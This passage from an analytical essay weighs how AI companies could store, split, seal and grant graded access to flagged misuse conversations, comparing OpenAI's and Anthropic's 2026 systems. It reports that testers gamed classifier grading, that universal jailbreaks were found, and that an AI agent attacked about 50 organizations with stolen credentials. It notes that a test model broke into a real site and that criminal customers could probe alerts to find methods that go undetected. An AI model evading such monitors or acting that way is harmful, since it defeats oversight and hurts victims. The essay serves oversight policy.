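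Anthropic's results answer part of this objection. Its 2025 classifiers blocked about 95% of a set of attacks that included kinds they had never seen in training, and hundreds of people have tried to defeat them since the first prototype. But paid testers have different incentives from criminals. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful testers mainly exploited the automatic grading of their answers, because that was the easiest way to win the money. A criminal needs instructions that work, not an answer that merely passes an automatic grader. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, and say that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

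A direct comparison would train one classifier on real flagged conversations and another on synthetic ones, then test both on real misuse that was in neither training set. There seems to be no published study of this kind for weapons or CSAM. Anthropic is well placed to run one, since its privacy policy lets it train safety models on flagged conversations. If the classifier trained on synthetic conversations did equally well, the company would have one less reason to keep flagged conversations for two years. If it did much worse, customers would at least know how much less misuse would be detected without training on real conversations.

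The case for substitutes probably differs by subject. Real attempts to build a biological weapon are so rare that even a company that kept everything might have too few examples to train on, and would need synthetic data anyway. Malware is common and lawful to write, so developers can generate it freely and check it against real samples. Real examples of CSAM are plentiful, but the law keeps most developers from using them.

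Real traffic is harder to replace when a company wants to measure false alarms, because the harmless conversations that cause them are hard to predict. People drafting rules about nuclear weapons may not anticipate a surge of questions about foreign news, and few people would think to test a safety classifier on games of Dungeons & Dragons, which some of Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged. A company can find these mistakes without keeping a permanent collection of the worst conversations. It needs a sample of ordinary ones and some time to read what the classifier flags, and it can delete the sample afterwards.

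The objection about offenders is strongest for the words they type, which are much easier to keep lawfully than the images. A text prompt isn't contraband in the US, so a company could delete the account details, keep the wording and train a prompt classifier on it. It could leave image detection to organizations that are legally allowed to hold the images. Kale and colleagues recommend that companies also share such prompts through trusted programs, because an offender banned from one service may type the same words into another.

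## The case for split custody: escrow, customer-held logs and sealed processing

Invented examples can train a detector, but investigating a particular user or appealing a ban requires the original content. Under split custody, somebody still keeps that content, but no single party has everything needed to read it. OpenAI and Anthropic both began offering business customers a system along these lines in the autumn of 2026. The idea is much older, and earlier attempts show some of the ways it can fail.

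### Splitting a key

A company could encrypt its archive and give the only key to an outsider. The company couldn't read the archive alone, but if the outsider lost the key, nobody could read it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir solved this problem in 1979 with *secret sharing*, which divides a secret among several holders so that a chosen number of them can recover it and any smaller group learns nothing about it.

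If the secret is 7, the company picks another number at random, say 3, and forms the line 7 + 3x. It works modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. At x = 1 the line gives 10. At x = 2 it gives 13, which leaves 2, and at x = 3 it gives 16, which leaves 5. Three people receive the shares (1, 10), (2, 2) and (3, 5).

Any two holders can work out the line. From (1, 10) to (2, 2) the value changes by −8, or 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from x = 1 gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. From (1, 10) to (3, 5) the value changes by −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps, so those holders also find a slope of 3 and the same secret.

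Someone with only (1, 10) learns nothing about the secret. It could be 7 with a slope of 3, 0 with a slope of 10, or 4 with a slope of 6. Every number from 0 to 10 fits exactly one slope, so even unlimited computing wouldn't help. To require three holders instead of two, the company would use a parabola instead of a line.

In practice the secret is a long encryption key, and the archive stays in one piece. It makes sense to use a separate key for each case, because otherwise people who combine their shares to read one conversation could read all of them.

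The US government tried a cruder arrangement in the 1990s. Its Clipper chip encrypted phone calls, and two federal agencies each held half of a key that would let police with a warrant decrypt them. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a caller could make the chip transmit a false access code, which made the two halves useless for decrypting the call. Few people bought the phones anyway, and the government gave up. Blaze's discovery still matters for escrow because a deposit may be worthless if the person under suspicion prepares it.

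### Apple's threshold of 30

Apple used secret sharing in the system it announced in August 2021 to detect known CSAM in photos being uploaded to iCloud. The iPhone would compute a perceptual hash of each photo and upload the photo with an encrypted "voucher". The voucher would contain a small copy of the photo, encrypted with a key unique to the account, and one share of that key. An outer layer of encryption would let Apple's servers read the share only if the photo's hash was on a list of known abuse images.

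Apple would therefore learn nothing from a family's holiday photos. Twenty-nine matches would give it 29 shares, which reveal as little about the key as one share does in the example above. With about 30, Apple could compute the key and open the small copies of the matching photos, but not those of the others. A reviewer would look at the opened copies before Apple closed the account and reported it to NCMEC. Phones would also send occasional fake matches with useless shares, so that Apple couldn't tell how close an account was to the threshold.

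Apple set the threshold to guard against false matches. It assumed the system would wrongly match one photo in a million. Someone with 10,000 photos would have about a 1% chance of a single false match, and 30 by accident would be practically impossible. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. That estimate is based on errors being independent, which is doubtful for twenty near-identical photos of the same bath. Within weeks of the announcement, researchers also extracted the hash function from Apple's software and made different harmless images that shared a hash.

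Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. Critics feared that governments would tamper with the hidden list, and they objected to scanning on people's own phones. Apple later adopted much of this argument, writing to a child-safety group in 2023 that such scanning could lead to a "slippery slope of unintended consequences". Survivors of abuse sued the company in 2024 for abandoning the system. Hardly anyone had criticized the secret sharing, which seems to have been the soundest part of the design.

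Apple's system would be hard to reuse for chatbot conversations, though. Apple could count matches because it had a list of known images, and nobody has a list of dangerous sentences. Using a threshold also meant Apple was prepared to miss a person with 20 known abuse images, which was controversial. A threshold of 30 would make no sense for pathogen questions, because one detailed answer may be the whole offense.

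### The two systems of 2026

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on August 19. It began a phased rollout to API customers on September 22, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the Florida consultancy Convective. Early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its page on data controls now refers customers to an appendix of that paper.

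According to Convective, PSP stores an exchange only when a classifier refers it for further checking or a sampling rule selects it. OpenAI's system then encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of where each record is, but no copy. If the customer has turned on its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key can't open the record by itself. Because OpenAI's software writes the records, a customer can't fill the archive with nonsense as a Clipper user could.

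Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1 to replace its June rule that it would hold the logs itself. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system entered public beta in late November. The customer stores its prompts and outputs in its own cloud account, where automated systems scan them and create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team when they find a suspicious pattern. According to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, the Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to open its own logs to find out what happened.

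| | OpenAI: PSP with zero data retention | Anthropic: EFS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Phased rollout since September 22 | Public beta since late November; Microsoft Foundry still to come |
| What the archive contains | Exchanges that a classifier or sampling rule selects | Prompts and outputs over a rolling period |
| Who holds the data | Customer, in its own cloud storage | Customer, in its own cloud storage |
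| Who holds the keys | OpenAI, plus the customer if it opts in | Customer, if it opts in |
| Who reviews | OpenAI's software, then the customer's staff | Anthropic's or the cloud provider's software, then the customer's staff |
| What happens on an alert | OpenAI receives a category and severity and decides whether to act; the customer gets the full alert | The customer receives a Safety Case and investigates |
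| What the announcements leave open | The sampling rate; how severe an alert must be before OpenAI acts | The length of the rolling period; what Anthropic learns of an alert |

Pogorelec reports that on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment. Anthropic therefore doesn't do the monitoring for some customers. Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options under EFS, and a customer that picks only one gets much less than the full arrangement. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider to store and move the data.

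What the two archives contain could matter a great deal. Suppose an attacker spreads an operation over 40 conversations, each too bland for the classifier to refer. If OpenAI's sampling rule picks 1% of conversations at random, the chance that it catches at least two of the 40 is about 6%. At 10%, the chance is about 92%. The sampling rate matters less if OpenAI's classifier refers fairly mild cases, but outsiders can't judge that without knowing the settings. EFS appears to keep everything for a while. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic hasn't said how long its monitoring window runs, so customers can't tell how slowly an attacker would have to work to escape it.

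Both designs also divide the history by customer. When each bank has its own storage and keys, one attacker using stolen access at three banks leaves a third of the evidence with each. The cross-account monitor that Brown and colleagues tested grouped similar requests from all users, which would be difficult under either design. OpenAI could still notice three alerts of the same category in one afternoon. Anthropic could do so only if it sees the alerts.

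OpenAI also has a mode called Private Retention, formerly "Eyes Off". With written notice, OpenAI can declare a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer, then keep that customer's content in encrypted logs on infrastructure OpenAI manages. It excludes these logs from human review "unless required by applicable law". In August OpenAI described storage on its own servers under keys that only the customer would hold, but it doesn't say on its data-controls page who holds the keys in Private Retention. If only the customer held them, OpenAI would find it hard to review the logs even when the law required it. Private Retention supports OpenAI's main text services but not image generation.

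### Why suspected CSAM stays with OpenAI

OpenAI scans every image and file API customers submit. It keeps any image flagged as possible CSAM, even under zero retention, citing its legal duty to report.

That duty doesn't require OpenAI to scan, but once it has chosen to, someone must look at what the classifier finds. After a report, OpenAI must also preserve the content for one year, so it can't rely on a copy that expires in a customer's storage after 30 days.

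Split custody would suit these images poorly in any case. Dividing an image's key between two companies might mean that both possess the image, and returning the file to the customer's storage could hand it back to the offender. Anthropic's September announcement doesn't mention CSAM, but the same reporting law applies to the company.

The exception does mean that a provider promising zero retention may still keep content from the customers who might least expect it. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google had closed a father's account after he photographed his son's swollen groin for a doctor. Police cleared him, but Google didn't restore the account. Strangers could likewise review some of the clinical photographs a children's hospital sends to OpenAI, even if the hospital stored the data itself or held the keys.

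If PSP selected the exchange, the prompt and response around a flagged image could be in the customer's storage, while OpenAI has the image and an index entry. Providers must preserve "reasonably accessible" material that gives context to a report, but a record that OpenAI can't open alone is arguably not accessible to it. Police would have to ask the customer for the text, preferably within the 30 days.

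### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Customer-held evidence works best when the customer is the victim. If a thief steals a bank's access key and uses it to attack the bank, the bank has every reason to read the alert, preserve the logs and call the police. It also knows which of its employees normally use the key and from where. The bank is similarly well placed when an AI agent exceeds its instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database, because its engineers can probably tell more quickly than Anthropic whether anyone asked the agent to do that.

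Alerting only the customer is harder to defend when the harm falls on outsiders. Pogorelec mentions an operation from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent attacked roughly 50 organizations, passing tasks to other agents and keeping stolen credentials between sessions. If the attack had come from a small software firm's account, the alert would have gone to the firm rather than to the victims. The firm might have investigated, or it might have done as little as possible for fear of liability.

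If the firm itself is criminal, EFS could help it. The Safety Case would show the firm that the monitoring had flagged something, and by changing its methods until the alerts stopped, the firm could learn which methods the system doesn't detect. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Pogorelec's account of the beta says whether Anthropic can suspend a customer that ignores its alerts. OpenAI's version is stronger here, because OpenAI learns the category and severity and can close the account. But it would have little information to act on, since an alert marked "cyber, severe" might refer to a break-in or a licensed security test.

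A wrongly accused customer can send OpenAI the relevant conversations and ask it to reconsider. The customer could send only the innocent ones, but OpenAI's index should show how many records exist, and a cryptographic hash of each record in the index would expose any editing. A customer willing to show OpenAI the material it had paid to keep private would therefore have a better appeal than most consumers get.

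Both companies limit these systems to customers they have approved. This should exclude many criminals, but it can't exclude a respectable company with one dishonest department.

Even an honest customer takes on work that the AI company used to do. Help Net Security notes that the customer must now staff the alert queue. Goldman Sachs already has people for this. A regional hospital with two security staff may not, and if most alerts are false, as base rates suggest, they will learn to ignore the queue. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS in an interview about PSP (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026) that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it.

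Customer-held logs may not feel much more private to employees either. Someone who asks Claude about a miscarriage on a work account might rather a stranger at Anthropic read the conversation than a colleague. The confidentiality rules that led customers to ask to hold their own logs protect clients and patients, but do little for employees.

Split custody also makes it harder for AI companies to improve their detectors. Anthropic can't use the stored content to train classifiers, Pogorelec reports, and its staff can't read the content that triggered a false alarm to see what went wrong. Unless customers volunteer corrections, the detector may keep making the same mistake for many customers.

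### Where the software reads the text

Encryption protects a stored conversation, but a monitor has to decrypt it to look for misuse. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, written before either system launched, distinguishes a promise that employees can't see the data from a promise that the company's systems can't. Both companies were making the first promise, but software written by their own engineers still reads everything it scans.

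*Confidential computing* is the main technical answer. It uses a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area inside a processor that protects both the data and the program working on it, as *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing* (2024) explains. For misuse detection it could work like this:

1. The monitoring software starts inside the sealed area, where the chip encrypts its memory. Even an administrator with full control of the server can't look inside.
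2. The chip computes a cryptographic hash of the software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. This step is called *attestation*.
3. The customer's key service checks the signature and compares the hash with that of an approved version. Only if they match does it release the key to the logs.
4. The software decrypts and reads the logs inside the sealed area, then sends out an alert and nothing else.

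Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* compares the sealed area to a digital vault that must be proven authentic before anyone puts data in it. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Apple already runs such a service for AI requests too demanding for a phone, and Meta runs one for WhatsApp. Anthropic has also set out principles for running its models this way, and its *Confidential Inference Paper* lists attestation and restricted operator access among the guarantees a service should give. Neither OpenAI, in its August preview, nor Anthropic, in its September announcement, said whether its monitoring would run in a sealed environment.

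The seals can fail against someone with physical access to the server. In October 2025, academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from sealed areas on recent Intel and AMD processors. With a stolen attestation key, a dishonest operator could make unapproved software look approved. An ordinary hacker couldn't do this remotely, but the people who run the data center have the easiest physical access to its servers, and the seal exists partly to keep them out.

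Attestation also proves only which program is running. The customer still has to know whether that program is acceptable, and a detection company won't want to publish its rules for attackers to study. In the abstract of a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the open problems. Updates are difficult because every new version of a classifier has a new hash, and a bank can't study a new version each week. An outside auditor could read the code in confidence and sign the hashes of versions that do what the company claims.

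The auditor would need to check what triggers an alert as well as what the alert contains. If OpenAI used 20 categories and 5 levels of severity, an alert could carry one of only 100 values, far too few to reveal the text of a conversation. But one alert is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. For example, software rewritten to raise an obscure category whenever a log mentioned a particular merger would reveal that the merger had been mentioned. Gogia thought the architecture was entirely feasible and that verifying it was the hard part. The same comparison of the two policies found that neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

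### Who can destroy the record

When reading a record requires both OpenAI's key and the customer's, neither party can read it alone, but either can make it unreadable. A guilty customer could make all its records unreadable by deleting one key. In OpenAI's key-management system for businesses, the customer's master key protects the keys that encrypt its data, according to OpenAI. If the customer stops using the system, its existing data becomes permanently inaccessible, according to OpenAI's *EKM technical FAQ*. The FAQ covers workspaces and not PSP, but any system that relies on a customer's key has the same property.

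PSP customers must set their storage to keep records for at least 30 days, according to Convective. This setting only prevents automatic deletion, so an administrator could normally still delete a file by hand. An AI company could require customers to use a stricter setting in Amazon's storage, which prevents even the account's owner from deleting a file before a set date, short of closing the whole account. The requirement for EFS is less clear. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says the 30-day requirement will remain, whereas The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* says customers will store the data under their own retention policies. If a customer could choose to keep data for only one day, the system would lose most of the history it is meant to search.

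With secret sharing, the AI company, the customer and an independent custodian could each hold one share of a decryption key, and any two shares would be enough to reconstruct it. The custodian would also keep a copy of the encrypted records so that the customer couldn't destroy the evidence. With the custodian's help, the customer could appeal even if the AI company refused to cooperate, and the company could investigate even if the customer refused. But the company and the custodian could then read a customer's conversations without its consent, which is what customers with zero retention were trying to avoid. The custodian might agree to act only on a court order or after a confirmed severe alert. Customers would then be trusting a policy again, although two organizations would have to break it instead of one.

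Customer-held logs also have a legal drawback. Under the old form of zero retention, if a law firm kept no copies of its AI conversations, its opponent in a lawsuit couldn't demand them from anybody. Now the firm may have up to 30 days of them in its own storage, along with a key. The same comparison noted that neither company had addressed whether someone suing the AI company could also obtain those logs.

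### Evidence lockers

For years, human rights investigators have asked for an independent custodian to hold evidence of war crimes, because social media companies keep deleting it. The International Criminal Court's 2017 arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, relied heavily on videos of killings, some of which his brigade's media unit had posted on Facebook. That summer, YouTube's new software for detecting extremist material removed thousands of videos of the war in Syria, many from people documenting attacks on civilians. In 2020 Human Rights Watch found that about 11% of the social media posts its reports had cited as evidence had disappeared.

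Human Rights Watch called for an independent body to preserve such material. The following year, the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, compared several designs for "digital lockers", some voluntary and some imposed by law. The platform would still remove a video from public view but send a copy to the locker, where accredited investigators could apply to see it. The EU's six-month preservation rule for terrorist content is much too short for this purpose, since war-crimes cases often begin years after the events.

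Keeping the material doesn't guarantee that investigators can get it. Facebook had preserved posts and accounts that it removed for their part in the violence against the Rohingya. Gambia, which had accused Myanmar of genocide at the International Court of Justice, asked a US court to make Facebook hand them over. A magistrate judge ordered disclosure in September 2021, but a district judge overturned most of that order in December, holding that the US law on the privacy of stored communications still protected content the company had taken down. The same law could also block disclosure from a locker for AI conversations, unless the user had consented to the transfer in advance.

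War footage is also easier to justify keeping. Someone usually posted it publicly, often because they wanted the world to see it, while a flagged chatbot conversation was private and its author is the suspect. Viewers learn very little from a film of an airstrike about how to carry one out, but a locker that collected every AI company's worst biology answers would be the most dangerous archive of its kind. It could hold only encrypted files and a single share of each key, so that a thief would find nothing readable. It would also need to be small, limited to confirmed serious cases without the million false alarms that come with them. Even then it couldn't take CSAM, for which the US already has something like a locker in NCMEC.

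## The case for graded access

Supporters of graded access think that who may read a stored conversation matters more than whether it is stored at all. A file that software scans but nobody opens does fairly little harm to privacy, and an investigator with a good reason can still get to the evidence. Split custody also needs access rules, because someone has to decide when the key holders may unlock a record and how much of it to show.

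### From automated scanning to a full copy

Suppose the user in our earlier example asked how to make a microbe more dangerous, and the model answered. A company could set people's access to that exchange anywhere from none at all to a copy they can take away.

| Grade | What a person sees | Who might need it | Main remaining risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated systems only | Nothing, unless the software raises an alert | Nobody | Nobody notices the software's mistakes |
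| Labels and summaries | "Biology, high risk: user sought help altering a microbe" | Analysts studying trends | The summary exaggerates or omits context |
| Redacted text | The conversation without names or technical steps | First reviewers, some detector builders | The missing detail would have settled the case |
| Full content in a locked environment | Everything, on a machine that blocks copying and logs each view | Specialists, appeal reviewers, auditors | The reader remembers it |
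| Export | A copy to keep | Police with a warrant | The company no longer controls the copy |

The company can redact a file differently for each reviewer, so that none of them learns both who made the request and how to carry it out. A reviewer judging intent needs the user's words but rarely the model's instructions, so the company can usually remove the instructions to protect the public. To protect the user, it can remove the user's name before a biologist assesses how dangerous the instructions are.

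Some of these grades are already in use. Anthropic defaults to automated scanning for its most capable models, with logged access for a few approved reviewers. US courts let defense experts examine CSAM at a government facility but not take a copy.

### How security researchers share malware

Security researchers have graded access to malware for years, largely by custom. *MalDICT* (2023), a collection of about 5.5 million malicious files, offers several levels of access in one release. Anyone can get each file's hash and labels describing the malware, along with disabled copies of the Windows programs. Researchers who want live files need a login to VirusShare, an archive with about 41.7 million samples, according to *EMBER2024* (2025).

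Researchers can disable a malicious program by blanking two fields in its header so that Windows won't run it. The code stays available for study or for training a detector. Harang and Rudd (2020) released about 10 million samples in this form in *SOREL-20M*. A person skilled enough to undo the change can find working malware elsewhere.

VirusShare admits people by invitation and can revoke their access at any time. Applicants email an administrator, and the site's stated audience includes "the morbidly curious", so the vetting is not strict. Its samples come in password-protected files, with the password printed on the home page. The password prevents accidents and stops antivirus software from deleting samples in transit, but it isn't meant to prevent theft.

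Other archives require even less. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, MalwareBazaar offers more than 1.1 million samples for free download, though it asks contributors not to upload worms, which spread by themselves. Hosting companies can be stricter. Zeltser recounts in *How to Share Malware Samples With Other Researchers* that the file host Mediafire suspended public access to a malware blog's samples after a Google security service reported them as harmful.

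Security teams often share written warnings under the Traffic Light Protocol. The sender marks a document red for named recipients only, amber for people in the recipient's organization who need it, green for the wider security community, or clear for everyone. *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, published by FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, requires recipients to get the sender's permission before sharing a document more widely than its color allows. No technology enforces this, so the protocol depends on recipients following the rules because they want to keep receiving warnings.

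Live malware samples can be handled safely with ordinary equipment. *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a team that kept its samples in an encrypted, restricted store and ran them only on isolated virtual machines. The team wiped leftover files after each experiment and kept the access logs. An AI company could treat malware from flagged conversations the same way. *A Research and Development Portfolio of GNN Centric Malware Detection* (2025) reports that some researchers publish only features computed from the malware, rather than the malware itself, partly because they fear legal liability.

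This model fits biological text poorly. Sharing malware widely helps defenders because an antivirus company can turn a new sample into a detection rule within hours. No defense against a new pathogen arrives that quickly. Text also cannot be disabled the way a program can, because an attacker can read any version that a biologist can check for accuracy.

### Biosecurity data levels

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose stricter grades for data about viruses, with five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) based on what an AI model could learn from the data.

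| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who gets access | Examples of controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Everyone | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users under managed access | Access logs, download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, persist or escape detection | Users with accredited identities | Hardware keys, watermarks |
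| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Users with approval for a particular use | Locked research environment, decoy data |
| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become worse than natural strains | Users who pass advance screening | As for BDL-3, plus facial recognition |

The vast majority of biological data would fall in BDL-0 and stay unrestricted. The rules would cover only new data, which is realistic because nobody can recall genomes that laboratories around the world have already downloaded.

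Experiments give the idea some support. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect complex organisms out of its training data, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. When some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained it further on human viruses, it got better at predicting their sequences. The boundaries between levels are less certain. The scheme assumes that measurements of how a virus behaves are more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone, but some models already predict viral fitness from sequences. If these models keep improving, much of the data in BDL-1 may be at the wrong level.

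Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues say the researchers endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI, which is a broader position and easier to support.

For BDL-3 and BDL-4, researchers would work in a *trusted research environment*, where they send their code to the data and only results that pass a check may leave. OpenSAFELY already handles English health records this way. An outside team could similarly test a misuse classifier on flagged conversations and receive the error rates without reading the chats. Training a classifier there would be harder, because a trained model can reveal fragments of its training data. Bloomfield and colleagues would bar researchers from taking out models trained on highly hazardous data, so the company would have to run the finished classifier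 itself.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises a worry about Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal to lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. Chinese scientists published the coronavirus genome in January 2020, when authorities had confirmed only a few dozen cases, and an official could reasonably have doubted that the outbreak was significant. A raw genome would be in BDL-1, so researchers might have faced only registration and logging. Even so, vaccine designers started work within days, and slow registration would have delayed them.

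*BioTIER* (2026) extends the idea from datasets to chatbot answers. It recommends that verified scientists under institutional oversight get answers on some subjects that models refuse to discuss with the public. The most restricted category would stay closed to almost everyone. SecureDNA's exemption tokens do something similar for laboratories that order DNA. *BioTIER* reports that nobody has yet deployed user verification systematically for AI biosecurity.

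### Exam questions and real chats

A test of whether a model has dangerous knowledge can reveal some of that knowledge. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and its partners published WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They wrote questions about knowledge close to the hazardous material and removed any they judged too sensitive. They made the questions public, but researchers had to request access to a related collection of biology papers used to make models forget such knowledge.

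Developers of more demanding tests have tended to keep them private. SecureBio, a nonprofit, withholds its Virology Capabilities Test from the public but lets AI companies use it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists the test among the outside evaluations of GPT-5. Secrecy also keeps the questions out of training data, as it does for the ARC Prize puzzles. The Frontier Model Forum has written guidance for its members on evaluation datasets about dual-use subjects and, according to its *Progress Update*, plans to share resources it considers too hazardous to publish.

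Researchers have shared real conversations more freely. In 2023 a team that included researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations between members of the public and 25 language models. The team tried to remove personal details but kept the unsafe requests so that others could study them. Anyone who accepted the license could download the full set, including more than 50,000 conversations that OpenAI's moderation software had flagged. The Allen Institute for AI was more careful with WildChat, a similar collection. It published the conversations that software judged non-toxic and required researchers to apply for the rest.

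Nobody appears to have traced an attack to either dataset. This is only mildly reassuring, because the models of 2023 had much less knowledge than today's. The users had also agreed to the release of their chats in return for free access. People who pay for ChatGPT or Claude have not agreed to this, so a company that wanted to publish flagged conversations would have to get their permission first or remove far more than their names.

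### Letting auditors in

In September 2026 leading AI companies promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its initial assessors.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the nonprofit's access. Transluce staff, whom OpenAI must approve, work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December on equipment it provides. They can read transcripts from earlier training and test runs and examine a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They may ask for more access, and will report publicly what OpenAI refused. Disputes go to OpenAI's contact person, then to its executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

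OpenAI may ask for redactions from the report, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The committee will receive the full version. Transluce otherwise controls what it writes, which improves on the terms OpenAI described in 2025, when outside testers needed the company's approval to publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such delays are standard practice for software flaws, but they can also suit a company with a product to launch.

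Apollo's agreement covers six people for four months. They can't publish what employees tell them unless they establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, according to Apollo's statement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. Because Apollo can disclose these limits, readers can judge how far to trust its conclusions.

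Critics doubt that this amounts to employee-like access, and Transluce itself says it doesn't. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported an objection from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo believed OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too far for Apollo to reach firm conclusions.

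Working on site prevents some accidents. Irregular, a security company, was testing OpenAI models in a simulated network that it had accidentally connected to the internet. The target's made-up name matched a real domain, and a model broke into the real site, according to OpenAI. An auditor who took home a collection of flagged conversations could make an equally simple mistake.

OpenAI's initial assessments focus on how models behave in training and internal use, so they won't show whether its reviewers judge customers' flagged conversations correctly. Under a similar arrangement, assessors could check this by reviewing 500 randomly chosen bans and 500 dismissed flags on a company computer and publishing the error rates. No conversation would leave the building. The assessors would have to leave out reported CSAM because US law doesn't let the company show it to them.

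Government institutes can provide staff who hold security clearances, which private auditors often lack. OpenAI has worked with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute under voluntary agreements, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic's nuclear classifier depended on government experts, who could judge examples that the company's own staff couldn't. But users may object more strongly to the government reading their requests than to a company doing so, and an audit shouldn't become a way around the warrant that US police normally need. Government testers can avoid these problems by using synthetic prompts, as the nuclear experts did.

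Companies also show hazardous material to each other. The Frontier Model Forum's members share information about attackers, findings about dangerous capabilities, and methods people have used to defeat their safeguards. Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes this from incident reporting and warns that a mechanism built for both purposes may serve neither. Engineers need technical detail quickly, while a regulator judging a company's conduct may need a fuller account of what happened.

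### Who gets approved

The Forum had six members in June, according to Meserole (2026): Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI was not a member, although its chatbot had produced sexualized images of children. Limiting access to a small group makes leaks less likely but can exclude the companies that most need help.

Vetting by institution can similarly exclude individuals who lack institutional backing. A university biologist can produce a letter from a biosafety committee, but an independent researcher or someone at a small laboratory in a poor country may have nobody to write one. Companies also have the least reason to approve the people most likely to embarrass them.

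Slow decisions can exclude people too. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and scientists complain that some refusals seem arbitrary and are hard to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want guaranteed deadlines, a neutral decision-maker and an independent appeal. An AI company could adopt all three for outside researchers without waiting for a law.

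### What reading does to reviewers

In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In Kenya, doctors diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder, the *Guardian* reported in 2024. Those moderators were involved in a lawsuit against the company, so the figure doesn't show how common the disorder is among moderators generally. In a 2024 survey by Ruth Spence and colleagues, moderators who saw distressing material more often also reported more psychological distress, though supportive coworkers weakened the link.

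Text can harm the people who review it, just as images can. *Time* reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labeling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence to help OpenAI build a detector for such content. One of them described recurring visions after reading a single passage.

Graded access can spare reviewers some of this harm by showing them only what a decision requires. Google researchers found in 2019 that showing images in grayscale significantly reduced the emotional impact on moderators, although fully blurred images were hard to work with. But graded access also concentrates the harm, because if only five people may open the worst files, those five see little else. A company that narrows access to protect its users should also limit the hours each reviewer spends on those files and pay for reviewers' care.

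### When the trusted person is the threat

According to its *Security Measures*, OpenAI runs background checks, where the law allows, on employees with access to customer data. Such checks cover only what someone has already done, so a person who passes can still misuse their access later. Peter Williams ran a division of the US defense contractor L3Harris that made hacking tools for Western governments, and had presumably passed every available check. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets, including at least eight components of such tools, and selling them to a Russian broker.

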